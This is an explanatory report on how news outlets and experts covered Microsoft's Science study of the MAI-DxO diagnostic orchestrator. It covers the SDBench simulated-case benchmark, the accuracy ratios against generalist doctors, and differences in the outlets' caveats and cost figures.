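# How the press and experts received Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosis study in Science (October and November 2026)

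## What did the Microsoft study test, and what did it find?

In October 2026, the journal *Science* published a study in which Microsoft's researchers compared how often the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) and a group of practising doctors correctly diagnosed simulated versions of past medical cases. MAI-DxO is software that directs a general language model, the kind of program that powers ChatGPT, to act as a panel of doctors discussing a case. It asks questions and orders tests in rounds until it settles on a diagnosis. This kind of software is called an orchestrator, and the language model it directs is its base model.

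The simulated test is called the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. Sequential diagnosis is how doctors ordinarily work. They start with little more than a patient's complaint, form a few guesses, and narrow them down with questions and tests until they decide they have enough evidence for a diagnosis.

Earlier tests of medical AI mostly skipped all this. They gave the model a summary of the history, examination and test results, and often a list of answers to pick from. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) made the Microsoft work public in a preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, before any journal had reviewed it. They argued that these earlier tests can make a model look better than it is. Because the tests present all the evidence at once, they tend to hide whether a model settles on a diagnosis too early, orders tests indiscriminately or sticks to its first guess.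 Researchers working on AMIE, a Google diagnostic system, had already used the same kind of difficult case that Microsoft chose, but they supplied a compact summary and asked for ten possible diagnoses. In SDBench the model has to gather the facts itself and then commit to one answer.

Programs that diagnose step by step are older than language models. G. Anthony Gorry and G. Octo Barnett described one in 1968, and Eric Horvitz, the last author of the Microsoft study, worked on others in the 1980s and 1990s. These programs calculated which finding would be most informative next, and in a few specialties they diagnosed as well as experts. They never came into wide use, because experts had to supply by hand the probabilities linking each finding to each disease.

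### One case from start to finish

*SDBench*, the release page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues that accompanies the *Science* paper, describes three roles in the benchmark. The diagnostic agent, a doctor or a program, takes the test. The gatekeeper, a language model, has the whole case file and releases only what the agent asks for. Another language model, the judge, grades the final answer. The 2025 preprint describes the same arrangement and includes a complete transcript of one case.

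The patient was a 63-year-old woman. The New England Journal of Medicine published her case on 26 June 2025, and the researchers ran MAI-DxO on it the same day, so the base model could hardly have learned the answer from the published article. The system started with three short sentences about her. The first two gave her age, her breathlessness and swelling, and the thickened soft tissue doctors had noticed at the back of the abdomen, in the middle of the chest, and around the heart and blood vessels. The third added only that someone had made a diagnosis.

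MAI-DxO first asked five questions about the patient's main symptoms, the course of her breathlessness, anything else she had noticed, her medicines and her past operations. The gatekeeper replied in clinical language. She had been short of breath on exertion for two months and needed three pillows to sleep. Her legs had swollen. She also had a dry mouth, was very thirsty and was passing a lot of urine. Five more questions about her eyes, joints, work, smoking and family revealed little.

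The system's questions in the third round were more pointed. It asked why she had started taking desmopressin, a drug that helps the body hold on to water, eight days before, and whether she had had any recent scans. The gatekeeper answered that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that causes heavy urination. CT and MRI scans had shown thickened tissue around both kidneys and the aorta.

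All fifteen questions together cost $300, because SDBench charges a fixed price for a doctor's visit, which covers conversation and physical examination, and counts a run of questions as one visit until the agent orders a test. Tests cost extra. A language model translates each order into the billing codes that American hospitals use, and the program looks up those codes in a large US health system's 2023 price list. When an order matches no code, which happens less than 2% of the time, a language model estimates the price. The scans in the third round added no cost because the system asked what earlier scans had shown instead of ordering new ones.

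By now MAI-DxO's leading candidate was IgG4-related disease, in which the immune system makes organs swell and scar. Its next candidates were Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which one type of immune cell builds up in the tissues, and then lymphoma. The system ordered a blood test for IgG4, an antibody, along with routine blood counts and two markers of inflammation. After the IgG4 level came back normal and the inflammation markers high, Erdheim-Chester disease moved to the top of the list. The system then ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney, X-rays of the leg bones, and a test of the biopsy for a mutation in the BRAF gene. All three results fitted Erdheim-Chester disease. MAI-DxO gave that as its diagnosis, matching the one in the journal, and kept it after a built-in prompt to confirm that it was sure.

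The gatekeeper had made up some of this evidence. The transcript labels each answer real or synthetic, but the doctors and programs taking the test never see the labels. Real answers come from the case file. When the file has no answer, the gatekeeper writes a synthetic one that fits the rest of the case. For this patient, the normal IgG4 level, the biopsy report and the leg X-rays were synthetic, while the mutation was real. The researchers had first tried having the gatekeeper reply "Not Available", but those replies let an agent work out which lines of inquiry the original doctors had not pursued.

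The drawback of this remedy is that the gatekeeper, a model whose file includes the correct diagnosis, writes some of the findings that lead to it. Nori and colleagues therefore gave it strict rules against interpreting results or offering hints. It must also refuse vague requests, so an agent that needs a blood count has to request a blood count, not "blood work". If one finding would settle the diagnosis by itself, the gatekeeper releases it only when the agent orders the exact test that would reveal it. A panel of physicians then checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies for leaks. They flagged eight as possible problems but, after discussing them, decided that none had given the diagnosis away. This review is decent evidence against outright leaks, but weaker evidence against subtler problems, such as synthetic results that are cleaner than a real laboratory's would be.

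In the last step, the judge compares the answer with the journal's diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5, based on substance because doctors can describe the same illness in different words. A 5 means the same disease or a more specific version of it. A 4 means the core disease is right but a secondary detail is missing or slightly off, which would leave treatment largely unchanged. A 3 means the answer is in the right general category but contains a major error, such as one about the cause or site of the disease. Only 4 and 5 count as correct, so "Erdheim-Chester disease" passed easily.

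A language model marks the diagnoses, so the researchers compared its marks with those of Microsoft's own physicians on 112 diagnoses, half from the best version of the system and half from doctors. The model and the physicians disagreed about whether the diagnosis was correct in five cases, and in four of those the physicians thought the model was too strict. The comparison gives no sign that the model favoured the system, though it used the 2025 versions of both.

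### How the panel chooses a step

In the 2025 design of MAI-DxO, the orchestrator instructs a single language model to speak as five characters, each with a narrow job. A Korean news report on the release, 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, described the system as several AI doctors who each offer a diagnosis and then debate it.

"Dr. Hypothesis" lists the three most likely diseases with a probability for each, and updates the probabilities after every new finding. "Dr. Test-Chooser" chooses up to three tests that would best distinguish between the listed diseases. "Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis, points out evidence that does not fit and proposes tests that could disprove it. "Dr. Stewardship" tracks the cost of testing, suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little. "Dr. Checklist" checks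 that the test names are valid and that the panel has not contradicted itself.

After this exchange the panel chooses one of the three moves the benchmark allows. It can ask up to five questions, order up to three tests, or commit to a diagnosis if its certainty has passed a threshold. In the transcript of the 63-year-old woman's case, when IgG4-related disease was the leading diagnosis, the Challenger said that signs of disease in the bones would favor Erdheim-Chester disease, but conceded that the antibody test was quicker and cheaper. Stewardship approved the order because every test in it was inexpensive. In the next round, after the antibody level came back normal, the Test-Chooser added the leg X-rays.

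Another case from the preprint shows how the panel can help. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, focused on a bad reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and gave a wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. When the same model ran inside MAI-DxO, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility in the first round that the patient had been exposed to a poison in the hospital. The system asked about hand sanitiser, the gatekeeper, answering for the patient, admitted to it, and a blood test confirmed it. The total cost was $795. Nori and colleagues found this case while reading through ones on which the two set-ups disagreed, so it illustrates how the panel works but is weak evidence of how much it helps overall.

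The panel also comes in several versions. One has no spending limit. A budgeted version keeps a running total and lets the panel cancel a test after seeing its price. An ensemble version runs several panels on the same case and has a further panel choose among their answers. The researchers built the orchestrator mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, but it can also run on other companies' models. The *Science* study used a newer base model, GPT-5, for its main tests.

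The journal version describes the system in much the same way. *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is More Than Twice as Good* (Yildirim, 2026), a report for the technology site Gizmodo, quoted the *Science* paper as describing a system that "simulates a panel of physicians". It listed the same kinds of role: proposing diagnoses, selecting tests, challenging assumptions and weighing costs.

### The cases and the doctors

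The first set, the NEJM cases, consists of 304 clinicopathological conferences from the New England Journal of Medicine. These are teaching cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, several pages long, which the journal prints because they are difficult and instructive. The final diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a tumour. For each case, the researchers cut the published account down to a few opening sentences and gave the rest to the gatekeeper.

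The *Science* study added a second set of cases that was not in the 2025 preprint. These emergency cases are 325 encounters in which a hospital admitted a patient from its emergency department. They come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of hospital records with patients' identities removed. On the release page, Nori and colleagues describe the MIMIC material as closer in form to a discharge summary, the note a hospital writes when a patient leaves. The illnesses are more typical of hospital patients than those in the first set. The gatekeeper, the judge and the estimated costs work the same way for both sets.

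Doctors took the test through the same gatekeeper. For the 2025 preprint, the researchers built a chat window in which a doctor saw the same opening sentences as the system, typed questions and test orders, and finally typed a diagnosis. The doctors had no limit on time or on the number of tests, and nobody told them whether their diagnoses were right. The researchers barred search engines, chatbots and all other online sources of medical information because the original articles are online and a search might have turned up the answer.

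That rule drew an obvious objection, since doctors look things up at work. The *Science* study reports the NEJM cases under two conditions. In one, the doctors had no reference materials. In the other, they could use textbooks and online references, according to EconoTimes' summary of Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). In both, the doctors were generalists working alone.

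### The scores

MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the NEJM cases. Generalist doctors scored 36.1% with reference materials and about 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and the doctors 46.8%. Yildirim reported these figures on the day of publication, and Antipov (2026) reported the same figures two days later in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab.

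Each percentage is the share of diagnoses that the judge would mark 4 or 5. SDBench does not cover treatment. The system scored about three points lower on the emergency cases than on the NEJM cases, while the doctors did better on the emergency cases than they had on the NEJM cases under either condition. That is roughly what one would expect if the emergency cases are closer to a generalist's daily work.

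MAI-DxO scored 83.2% without a spending limit. Versions with a budget were a few points less accurate, but their investigations cost less. Antipov pointed out that GPT-5 scored nearly as high without the panel, so "the system" in these comparisons means the panel and its base model together.

The 2025 preprint has the same title and the same fifteen authors as the *Science* paper, but its main results come from a different base model, o3, and its doctors worked only under the stricter condition. Its scores are therefore not directly comparable with the ones above, even where they look similar.

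### What Microsoft released

The preprint appeared in June 2025, and Microsoft AI presented it at the end of that month in a post titled *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. *Science* published the paper on 22 October 2026, and Microsoft AI released a second post, *Building Medical Superintelligence*, the same day. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft announced the scores on both sets of cases and the accuracy of a cheaper version of the system, and said it would next run a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

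박 reported that Microsoft also promised researchers the code for running the evaluation and the algorithm that estimates costs. The SDBench release page links to a public code repository. It lists the gatekeeper, the judge and a simple diagnostic agent that runs on GPT-5 by default, but not MAI-DxO. An outside group can therefore test its own model on the benchmark, but it would need more than the listed parts to repeat Microsoft's main result.

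The cases are harder to get than the code. The New England Journal licenses the NEJM cases, and users must obtain credentials, complete training and accept a data use agreement to get the MIMIC cases. For people without access, the repository includes five invented cases in the journal's style, which Nori and colleagues offer for development and testing, not for reporting a model's diagnostic performance.

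## Who reported the study, and whom did they ask?

The news agency Reuters and the technology sites TechCrunch and The Verge are the only newsrooms known to have interviewed people about the study. The three people they are known to have interviewed all work for Microsoft and are among the study's fifteen authors. Dominic King, a doctor, runs the health unit at Microsoft AI, the division that released MAI-DxO. Harsha Nori, the study's first author, heads AI work in that unit. Mustafa Suleyman is Microsoft AI's chief executive.

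Many of the other reports rely on the *Science* paper, Microsoft's announcement, or earlier coverage by one of those three newsrooms, so the number of headlines is a poor guide to how many people looked into the result.

### One Reuters interview in many outlets

On the day of publication, Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, reported for Reuters that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians at solving complex cases. The headline describes the tool's method, and the comparison with doctors comes in the first sentence. KSL, a news site in Utah, carried the full text that evening. The two- to three-minute article draws on an interview with the "research leaders" and quotes two of them, King and Nori.

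King used the interview to criticise older tests of medical AI. He said models now get full marks on multiple-choice questions, but "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." Nori said the team had also measured how carefully the system investigates a case. Both were recommending a benchmark that Microsoft built, and Lapid quotes nobody from outside the company in reply. She also doesn't quote a doctor from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital that will work with Microsoft on the next study.

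The story reports that the system was more than twice as accurate as the doctors, but it gives no accuracy scores. Its only percentage is the 100% in King's remark about multiple-choice tests. It omits that the doctors were right in 36% of the difficult cases and that the system was wrong in about one case in six.

Lapid also states no limits outright. An attentive reader could infer a few from her report that the doctors were general physicians, the cases were "highly unusual and confusing", the emergency scenarios came from a database, and the hospital tests are still to come. But she presents none of these facts as a reason for caution, and she never writes that the cases were simulations. She uses the word "simulated" once, to describe the panel of AI doctors. Someone reading quickly could easily think that the system had examined real patients.

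This was the version that newspapers and radio stations reprinted. An American radio station, 93.3 The Drive, posted it under Lapid's name. By the next day it had also run in the Daily Maverick in South Africa, The Express Tribune in Pakistan and the Deccan Chronicle in India. All five kept the headline, changing only capital letters and quotation marks. The Express Tribune added a subheading taken almost word for word from the story's second sentence.

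The coverage in five outlets across four countries came from one reporter and two Microsoft employees. The three newspapers outside the United States listed the author only as "Reuters", which properly credited the agency. A reader who saw the story in two of these outlets would have read the same interview twice.

Some reports in other languages probably belong to the same group. Τσαϊλάρη (2026), in *Εργαλείο τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της Microsoft διαγιγνώσκει ασθένειες με διπλάσια ακρίβεια*, wrote for the Greek edition of HuffPost on 23 October that the tool was twice as accurate as general physicians at solving complex medical cases. Lapid's opening sentence is nearly identical. Madhyamam (2026), a news outlet in Malayalam, the language of the Indian state of Kerala, opened its 24 October report with the same comparison in much the same words. Its headline, like Lapid's, describes the AI as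 diagnosing "like a doctor".

It is less clear whether Fox Business drew on Lapid's report. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, wrote that the system works "step by step" and simulates "a panel of clinical experts", and both phrases appear in Lapid's first two sentences. But Lapid credits her description of the panel to the study, so Revell may have taken it from there. Similar wording is only a hint, since journalists who summarise the same finding in one sentence often write much the same thing.

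### What the other interviews added

TechCrunch reported on the study within hours of its release. 박 cited that report shortly after noon on 23 October in Seoul, when it was still the night of 22 October in New York. The next day a Ukrainian site ran Сизов (2026), *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* ("Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnosis in difficult cases"). The article is apparently a translation of TechCrunch's report, since King and Suleyman make their remarks to TechCrunch in it and its chart comes from TechCrunch's website. Later statements about TechCrunch's report rely on this Ukrainian text.

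Like Lapid, TechCrunch's reporter quoted no outside expert. The reporter interviewed King and Suleyman and got a further comment from a Microsoft spokesperson, but tested the company's account at two points where Lapid did not. Right after giving the main scores, the reporter warned that specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard, and that they were not part of the comparison. Later, the reporter used the study's own results to argue that much of the improvement comes from stronger base models, with the orchestrator adding some more.

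Microsoft's researchers responded to that second point by saying that gains naturally shrink as models approach the highest possible score, and the spokesperson said that the orchestrator is meant to improve cost as well as accuracy. So a report with only company sources can still be critical if the reporter has gone through the results. An outside expert might have found more, but anyone with the paper could check the point about base models.

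TechCrunch also gave readers a better idea of what the interviewees stand to gain. Microsoft already sells doctors software for dictation and radiology, and it sees MAI-DxO as an extension of that business. It is working with the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, on a base model for health care that it plans to release next year. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI company that Google bought in 2014. DeepMind later bought King's start-up, which made an app for managing clinical tasks, and the two men launched DeepMind's health division together. Suleyman told TechCrunch that they were true believers. This background helps readers judge their enthusiasm, though it doesn't make their figures wrong.

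The same report compared the study with those of Microsoft's rivals. Google and OpenAI have also claimed that their AI matches or beats doctors. That month, Google had published a study in *The Lancet* that tested its own diagnostic system, AMIE, in real emergency visits and was carried out with the same Boston hospital. Lapid mentions neither company. She also leaves out "medical superintelligence", Suleyman's phrase for Microsoft's goal, which appears at the start of the TechCrunch report and in the title of Microsoft AI's announcement.

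One sentence in the Ukrainian text misstates the cost figures, which run to thousands of dollars a case. They are the estimated prices of visits and tests, but Сизов describes them as the estimated cost of running the AI. The mistake may come from TechCrunch or from the translation.

The Verge interviewed Suleyman too. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Says Its New AI Is Better at Diagnosing Patients*, a report for the technology site Futurism, quotes two passages from that interview. In them Suleyman, one of the study's authors, gives his forecast for health care but no new evidence about the test.

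### How the headlines put it

Most English-language headlines attributed the claim to Microsoft. Revell's, Landymore's and Yildirim's (for Gizmodo) begin "Microsoft says", and two others begin "Microsoft claims". This helps readers, but it can also let an editor print a strong claim without vouching for it.

The headlines were less precise about which doctors the system had beaten. Revell's specifies "generalist doctors", but in the title Fox Business gave the same page for browsers and search engines, the tool diagnoses complex cases "twice as well as doctors". Τσαϊλάρη's headline omits the word "general", but her summary includes it. Landymore's full headline sets the AI against "Real Doctors", which suggests the whole profession and not just generalists.

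Reports also differed on the size of the advantage. The Indian news site ummid.com published *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) on 23 October, the same day that Reuters' "more than twice" appeared elsewhere in India. To its credit, ummid.com wrote directly under the headline that the result came from "controlled tests".

The two most dramatic headlines were Eastern European. Spider's Web ran *Nowa AI Microsoftu zmiażdżyła lekarzy w testach. Wyniki przerażają* (2026), which is Polish for "Microsoft's new AI crushed doctors in tests. The results are terrifying." The headline of Antipov's Russian article for SecurityLab described doctors losing to GPT-5 in disgrace.

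Both articles are more careful than many with calmer headlines. Antipov pointed out how well GPT-5 did without the panel. Spider's Web listed limits that the study's researchers had acknowledged. They had tested the system in a controlled setting and on written case descriptions. The tests did not include reading medical images, coping with the incomplete accounts that patients give, or following patients' health over the long term. No other report is known to have printed as full a list. Microsoft's own researchers had first acknowledged several of the limits that the press reported.

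EconoTimes ran the plainest headline, which gave a score of 83% on a "Complex Case Benchmark" and didn't mention doctors. Its subheading added that the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes". Someone who read only those two lines would have had a fair idea of what Microsoft had tested.

### Errors that crept in

Some reporters changed small details when they retold Microsoft's account. 박 called the test on the difficult cases a "clinical validation", a term that usually implies patients, although SDBench has none. 박 also wrote that Microsoft was already starting its study at the Boston hospital. But Lapid, who had interviewed the researchers, wrote that they would do this next, and EconoTimes also described the study as planned.

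Reporters disagreed about cost too. 박 wrote that the system cut the estimated cost of diagnosis to a half or a third of what "existing systems" cost. Landymore, citing Microsoft's announcement, gave the same proportions but relative to the human doctors' costs. Landymore's version is more likely to be right, because Lapid also reported a saving against doctors, and the figures in the Ukrainian text show a smaller saving against GPT-5 alone, from about $8,400 a case to roughly $5,400.

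Landymore made a mistake elsewhere by writing that "unlike previous studies" this one made the AI approach a case as a doctor would. Programs had done that since the 1960s, and so had the systems in Microsoft's own preprint. Lapid wrote more cautiously that existing medical AI "typically" takes in everything at once.

None of these slips changes the main result, but a reader who checked a detail against a second report could have been confirming someone's paraphrase rather than what the paper said.

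### The later reports

After the first two days, writers tended to put the study's limits nearer the top of their articles. Landymore's article of 25 October opens with the AI surpassing human doctors "according to its own study, at least". Two paragraphs later, Landymore writes that a controlled benchmark leaves the system's usefulness in real medicine open to debate. Landymore also notes that the study was peer-reviewed, meaning that other researchers had examined it before *Science* accepted it.

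IBTimes UK published Rhea Mae Acibario's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) on 27 October. The full headline ends with "Than Real Doctors", as Landymore's had two days before. The subheading corrects the impression this gives by explaining that the research used simulations, not consultations with real patients.

Fox News' consumer column *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), which a Maryland radio station carried on 1 November, has the word "simulated" in its headline. After giving the scores, the writer warns of "an important catch": the research took place in a simulation, and the doctors were not specialists working together. The column was franker about the test than the Reuters story had been.

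The pattern has exceptions, since TechCrunch published its warning about specialists on the first day and Spider's Web published its long list on the second. Later writers may have had more time, or more of other people's reporting to draw on. Still, Lapid's text, the most widely reprinted of these, has among the fewest caveats.

The technology outlet 字母榜 wrote a long Chinese feature on the study, 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), which also appeared on 27 October. Its headline means roughly "Top journal vindicates the 'AI doctor'" and continues with the claim that the panel was far more accurate than humans. The writer retells a case from the paper and makes clear that it was a simulation based on an old record.

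The patient in that case had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve damage, ordered one test after another and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums and lost teeth with the patient's gastric bypass, an operation that can reduce nutrient absorption, and with the fact that the patient seldom ate fruit. It suggested scurvy, a disease caused by a lack of vitamin C, and a blood test confirmed the diagnosis.

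字母榜 gave much of the credit to "Dr. Challenger", the panel's dissenter. According to its feature, the researchers reviewed some of the cases and found that GPT-5 and o3 sometimes stuck too long to a first impression when they worked without the panel. The scurvy case illustrates this, but Microsoft's researchers picked it, so it is no better as evidence than the hand sanitiser case in their preprint.

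The table compares the reports. It lists a limit only if the writer states it or it appears in the headline. Just mentioning the upcoming hospital study does not count as stating a limit. A dash means the point is not established either way.

| Date | Report | Result as headlined | Interviewed | Limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct | Reuters (Lapid) | AI diagnoses "sequentially" like a doctor | King, Nori | None |
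| 22 Oct | TechCrunch (through Сизов) | AI outperforms doctors in difficult cases | King, Suleyman | Generalist doctors, no specialists |
| By 25 Oct | The Verge (through Landymore) | – | Suleyman | – |
| 23 Oct | Fox Business (Revell) | AI outperforms generalist doctors | – | – |
| 23 Oct | 박 | "Better than a doctor" | Nobody; cites TechCrunch | Generalist doctors, no specialists |
| 23 Oct | Spider's Web | AI "crushed" doctors | – | Controlled setting, text only, no long-term follow-up |
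| 23 Oct | ummid.com | Up to four times more accurate | – | Controlled tests |
| 24 Oct | EconoTimes | 83% on a benchmark | – | Simulation, no patient outcomes |
| 25 Oct | Futurism (Landymore) | AI better than "real doctors" | Quotes The Verge's interview | Controlled benchmark, value in practice unsettled |
| 27 Oct | IBTimes UK | AI better than "real doctors" | – | Simulation, no real patients |
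| 27 Oct | 凤凰网 | Panel far more accurate than humans | – | Simulation of past cases |
| 1 Nov | Fox News | AI beats doctors in a "simulated" test | – | Simulation, no specialist teams |

No report in the table is known to have warned that Microsoft's choice of cases might affect the scores, though several called the cases difficult or unusual.

### The outside experts

Only one outside expert is known to have commented on the study by name in these weeks. Yusuf Yeşil, a physician who writes about medical AI, published a short comment on his own website, *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026). He has no known tie to the authors, but he has a professional interest in the field, since his site gives his medical degree and advertises products and research services alongside the commentary.

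Yeşil posted on 22 October, with a headline that was more exact than most because it specified both "generalists" and "hard cases". He mainly argued that the panel raises accuracy but the base models "still do the heavy lifting". TechCrunch's reporter reached much the same conclusion from the study's results. Their agreement gives the point some support, although both were reading Microsoft's data and neither had run the system.

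Landymore linked to another Futurism article, about the American Medical Association's response to AI doctors. Otherwise, the outside scrutiny behind the coverage came from the reviewers at *Science*, who had examined the paper before any of these reports appeared. Every reporter who cited the journal was relying on that same review.

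## Why did some reports say twice as accurate and others four times?

The reports compared the system with different groups of doctors. On the NEJM cases, MAI-DxO was right 83.2% of the time and doctors with reference materials were right 36.1% of the time, a ratio of 2.3. Doctors without references scored about 22%, a ratio of 3.8, which some writers rounded to four. On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and doctors scored 46.8%, a ratio of only 1.7.

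### Who used which comparison

Reports most commonly said that MAI-DxO was "more than twice" as accurate as physicians. Reuters explained that the comparison was with general physicians "using textbooks and the internet". Fox News gave the two percentages and added that the ratio held under the study's testing conditions. Revell, Landymore, Сизов and Gizmodo's headline also used this ratio.

These writers made the same comparison as the summary of the *Science* paper. The passage of that summary quoted by ummid.com compares the system with the doctors who scored 36.1% and 46.8%, and leaves out the 22%. According to EconoTimes, Microsoft's announcement included that lower score, so a reporter who worked from the announcement could choose either ratio.

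ummid.com chose the larger one for its headline, "up to 4 times more accurate", though its article gives all three percentages, so a reader can redo the division. Homola (2026), in *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla*, a report for the Czech technology site SMARTmania, wrote that the system outperformed doctors almost fourfold. This was not a credulous article. Homola's next sentence points out that all the cases came from archives, and the headline adds that the AI has yet to see a real patient.

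Homola also gives the doctors' score as 22 to 36%, as does Yesil, who gives no ratio. The two numbers are averages under two sets of rules, but writing them as a range makes them look like the scores of the worst and best doctors.

박 reported accuracy ratios of 3.7, 2.3 and 1.7 in the body of the Korean article, but its subheading gives 3.7 for both rare diseases and emergencies, although the emergency figure is 1.7. Blanco (2026), in *MAI-DxO de Microsoft*, an article on the web-hosting company Donweb's Spanish-language blog, gave separate ratios of 2.3 to 3.7 for the difficult cases and 1.7 for the emergency ones. Both writers give 3.7, although 83.2 divided by 22 is closer to 3.8. They may both have dropped the second decimal, or Microsoft may have worked from an unrounded doctors' score slightly above 22%.

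### The older "four times"

The "four times" claim was already circulating before the *Science* paper. In the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues reported that a cost-conscious version of MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 20%, and they described the system's accuracy as four times higher. Their most accurate version scored 85.5%, about 4.3 times the doctors' score.

Some reports still used these figures in 2026. On 29 June, four months before the journal version appeared, Space Daily (2026) put 85.5% and 20% in the headline of *Microsoft’s experimental AI diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly solved up to 85.5% of*. These were the latest figures at the time, and Space Daily explained that the study was a preprint and that the doctors had worked under restrictions.

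The ratio fell from about four to just over two mainly because the doctors' score rose from 20% to 36.1% when they were allowed to use references. Under the old rule, without references, they scored about 22%, much as before. The system's score also fell, from 85.5% to 83.2%, but this hardly affected the ratio. At 85.5%, it would still have been only 2.4 times as accurate as the doctors with references.

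### What the ratios hide

The table sets out each comparison with the gap in percentage points and the share of cases that each side got wrong.

| Comparison | System correct | Doctors correct | Ratio | Gap (points) | System wrong | Doctors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, doctors with references | 83.2% | 36.1% | 2.3 | 47.1 | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| NEJM cases, doctors without references | 83.2% | about 22% | 3.8 | about 61 | 16.8% | about 78% |
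| Emergency cases | 80.3% | 46.8% | 1.7 | 33.5 | 19.7% | 53.2% |
| 2025 preprint, most accurate version | 85.5% | 20% | 4.3 | 65.5 | 14.5% | 80% |
| 2025 preprint, cost-conscious version | 79.9% | 20% | 4.0 | 59.9 | 20.1% | 80% |

A ratio like this depends heavily on the doctors' score. Since the doctors got 46.8% of the emergency cases right, even a perfect system could have been only 2.1 times as accurate as they were. On the NEJM cases, a perfect system would have been 2.8 times as accurate as doctors with references and 4.5 times as accurate as doctors without them. The ratio fell from 2.3 on the NEJM cases to 1.7 on the emergency cases mostly because the doctors did better on the emergency cases. The system's own score fell by about three points.

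The gap is easier to picture in percentage points. In a hundred NEJM cases, the system would correctly diagnose about 47 more than doctors with access to references. In a hundred emergency cases, it would correctly diagnose 33 or 34 more.

Comparing error rates instead of accuracy gives different ratios. On the NEJM cases, doctors with references were wrong 3.8 times as often as the system, and on the emergency cases 2.7 times as often. The 3.8 happens to match the accuracy ratio for doctors without references, so a headline writer could also have got "almost four times" from the journal's own comparison by counting errors.

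The percentages also imply that the system missed about 51 of the 304 NEJM cases and 64 of the 325 emergency cases. Readers could not tell from the ratio in "four times more accurate than doctors" that it got this many diagnoses wrong.

### How exact are the scores?

A score on 304 cases depends partly on chance, because another 304 cases of the same kind would have produced a slightly different score. The usual approximate 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of cases. The system's 83.2% on 304 cases has a margin of 4.2 points either way, or a range of about 79% to 87%. Its 80.3% on 325 cases has a margin of 4.3 points, or a range of about 76% to 85%.

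These margins are wide enough that the three-point difference between the system's two scores could be due to chance. But they account only for random variation in which cases were sampled. Nori and colleagues used consecutive cases that the journal had published between 2017 and 2025, and the margins don't measure how the system would do on patients unlike those.

The margin of error for the doctors' accuracy depends on how many cases they attempted, and no known news report gives that number. Landymore and Blanco both write as if the doctors attempted the same cases as the system. If the doctors attempted all 304, the margin of error on their 36.1% is 5.4 points, and the true ratio of the system's accuracy to theirs is probably between 2.0 and 2.7.

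The doctors may have worked on fewer cases. For the 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest cases as a hidden test. When they later compared the judge's marks with physicians' marks, they drew one human diagnosis for each of those 56 cases. This suggests that the doctors diagnosed the hidden test cases, and perhaps no others.

If the doctors in the *Science* study also took only 56 NEJM cases, the margin of error on their accuracy grows to 12.6 points, giving a range of about 24% to 49%. The ratio of MAI-DxO's accuracy to theirs could then be from about 1.6 to 3.3. Having several doctors attempt each case would narrow the range somewhat, but less than the same number of independent answers would, because doctors are likely to get the same cases wrong.

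None of this removes the system's lead, since even the top of the doctors' wider range is about 30 points below the bottom of the system's. "More than twice" is a fair summary of the best estimate, though a repeat of the test could quite easily produce a ratio below two.

### Cheaper than whom?

The reports also differ in what they compare the system's cost to. Landymore's "half or even one third" is relative to the human doctors' cost, while 박's figure is relative to the cost of "existing systems". Blanco made both comparisons, writing first that the system costs a half or a third as much as a doctor's typical route to a diagnosis, and then that a version that scored 81% costs less than half as much as comparable systems. EconoTimes reported only the comparison with other systems.

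Reuters reported a saving compared with doctors, which seems to support Landymore, and IBTimes UK also wrote of lower estimated testing costs. But neither is known to have said how large the saving was, and the dollar figures fit 박's wording better.

The 2025 preprint is the clearest guide because it gives costs for both the doctors and an ordinary language model. The last column shows the average cost of a case divided by the share of cases diagnosed correctly.

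| 2025 preprint | Correct | Average cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 | about $14,800 |
| o3 without the panel | 78.6% | $7,850 | about $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO, cost-conscious | 79.9% | $2,397 | about $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO, most accurate | 85.5% | $7,184 | about $8,400 |

The cost-conscious version spent 19% less per case than the doctors and 69% less than the existing model o3 did alone.

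The newer figures support the same conclusion. Сизов and Blanco both put the cost of the version that scored 83% at roughly $5,400 a case. That would be half of what the doctors spent only if they spent nearly $11,000 a case, more than three times the 2025 average. Doctors with textbooks to hand might order more tests, but probably not that many more. The $5,400 is about a third less than the $8,400 for GPT-5 alone, not a third as much.

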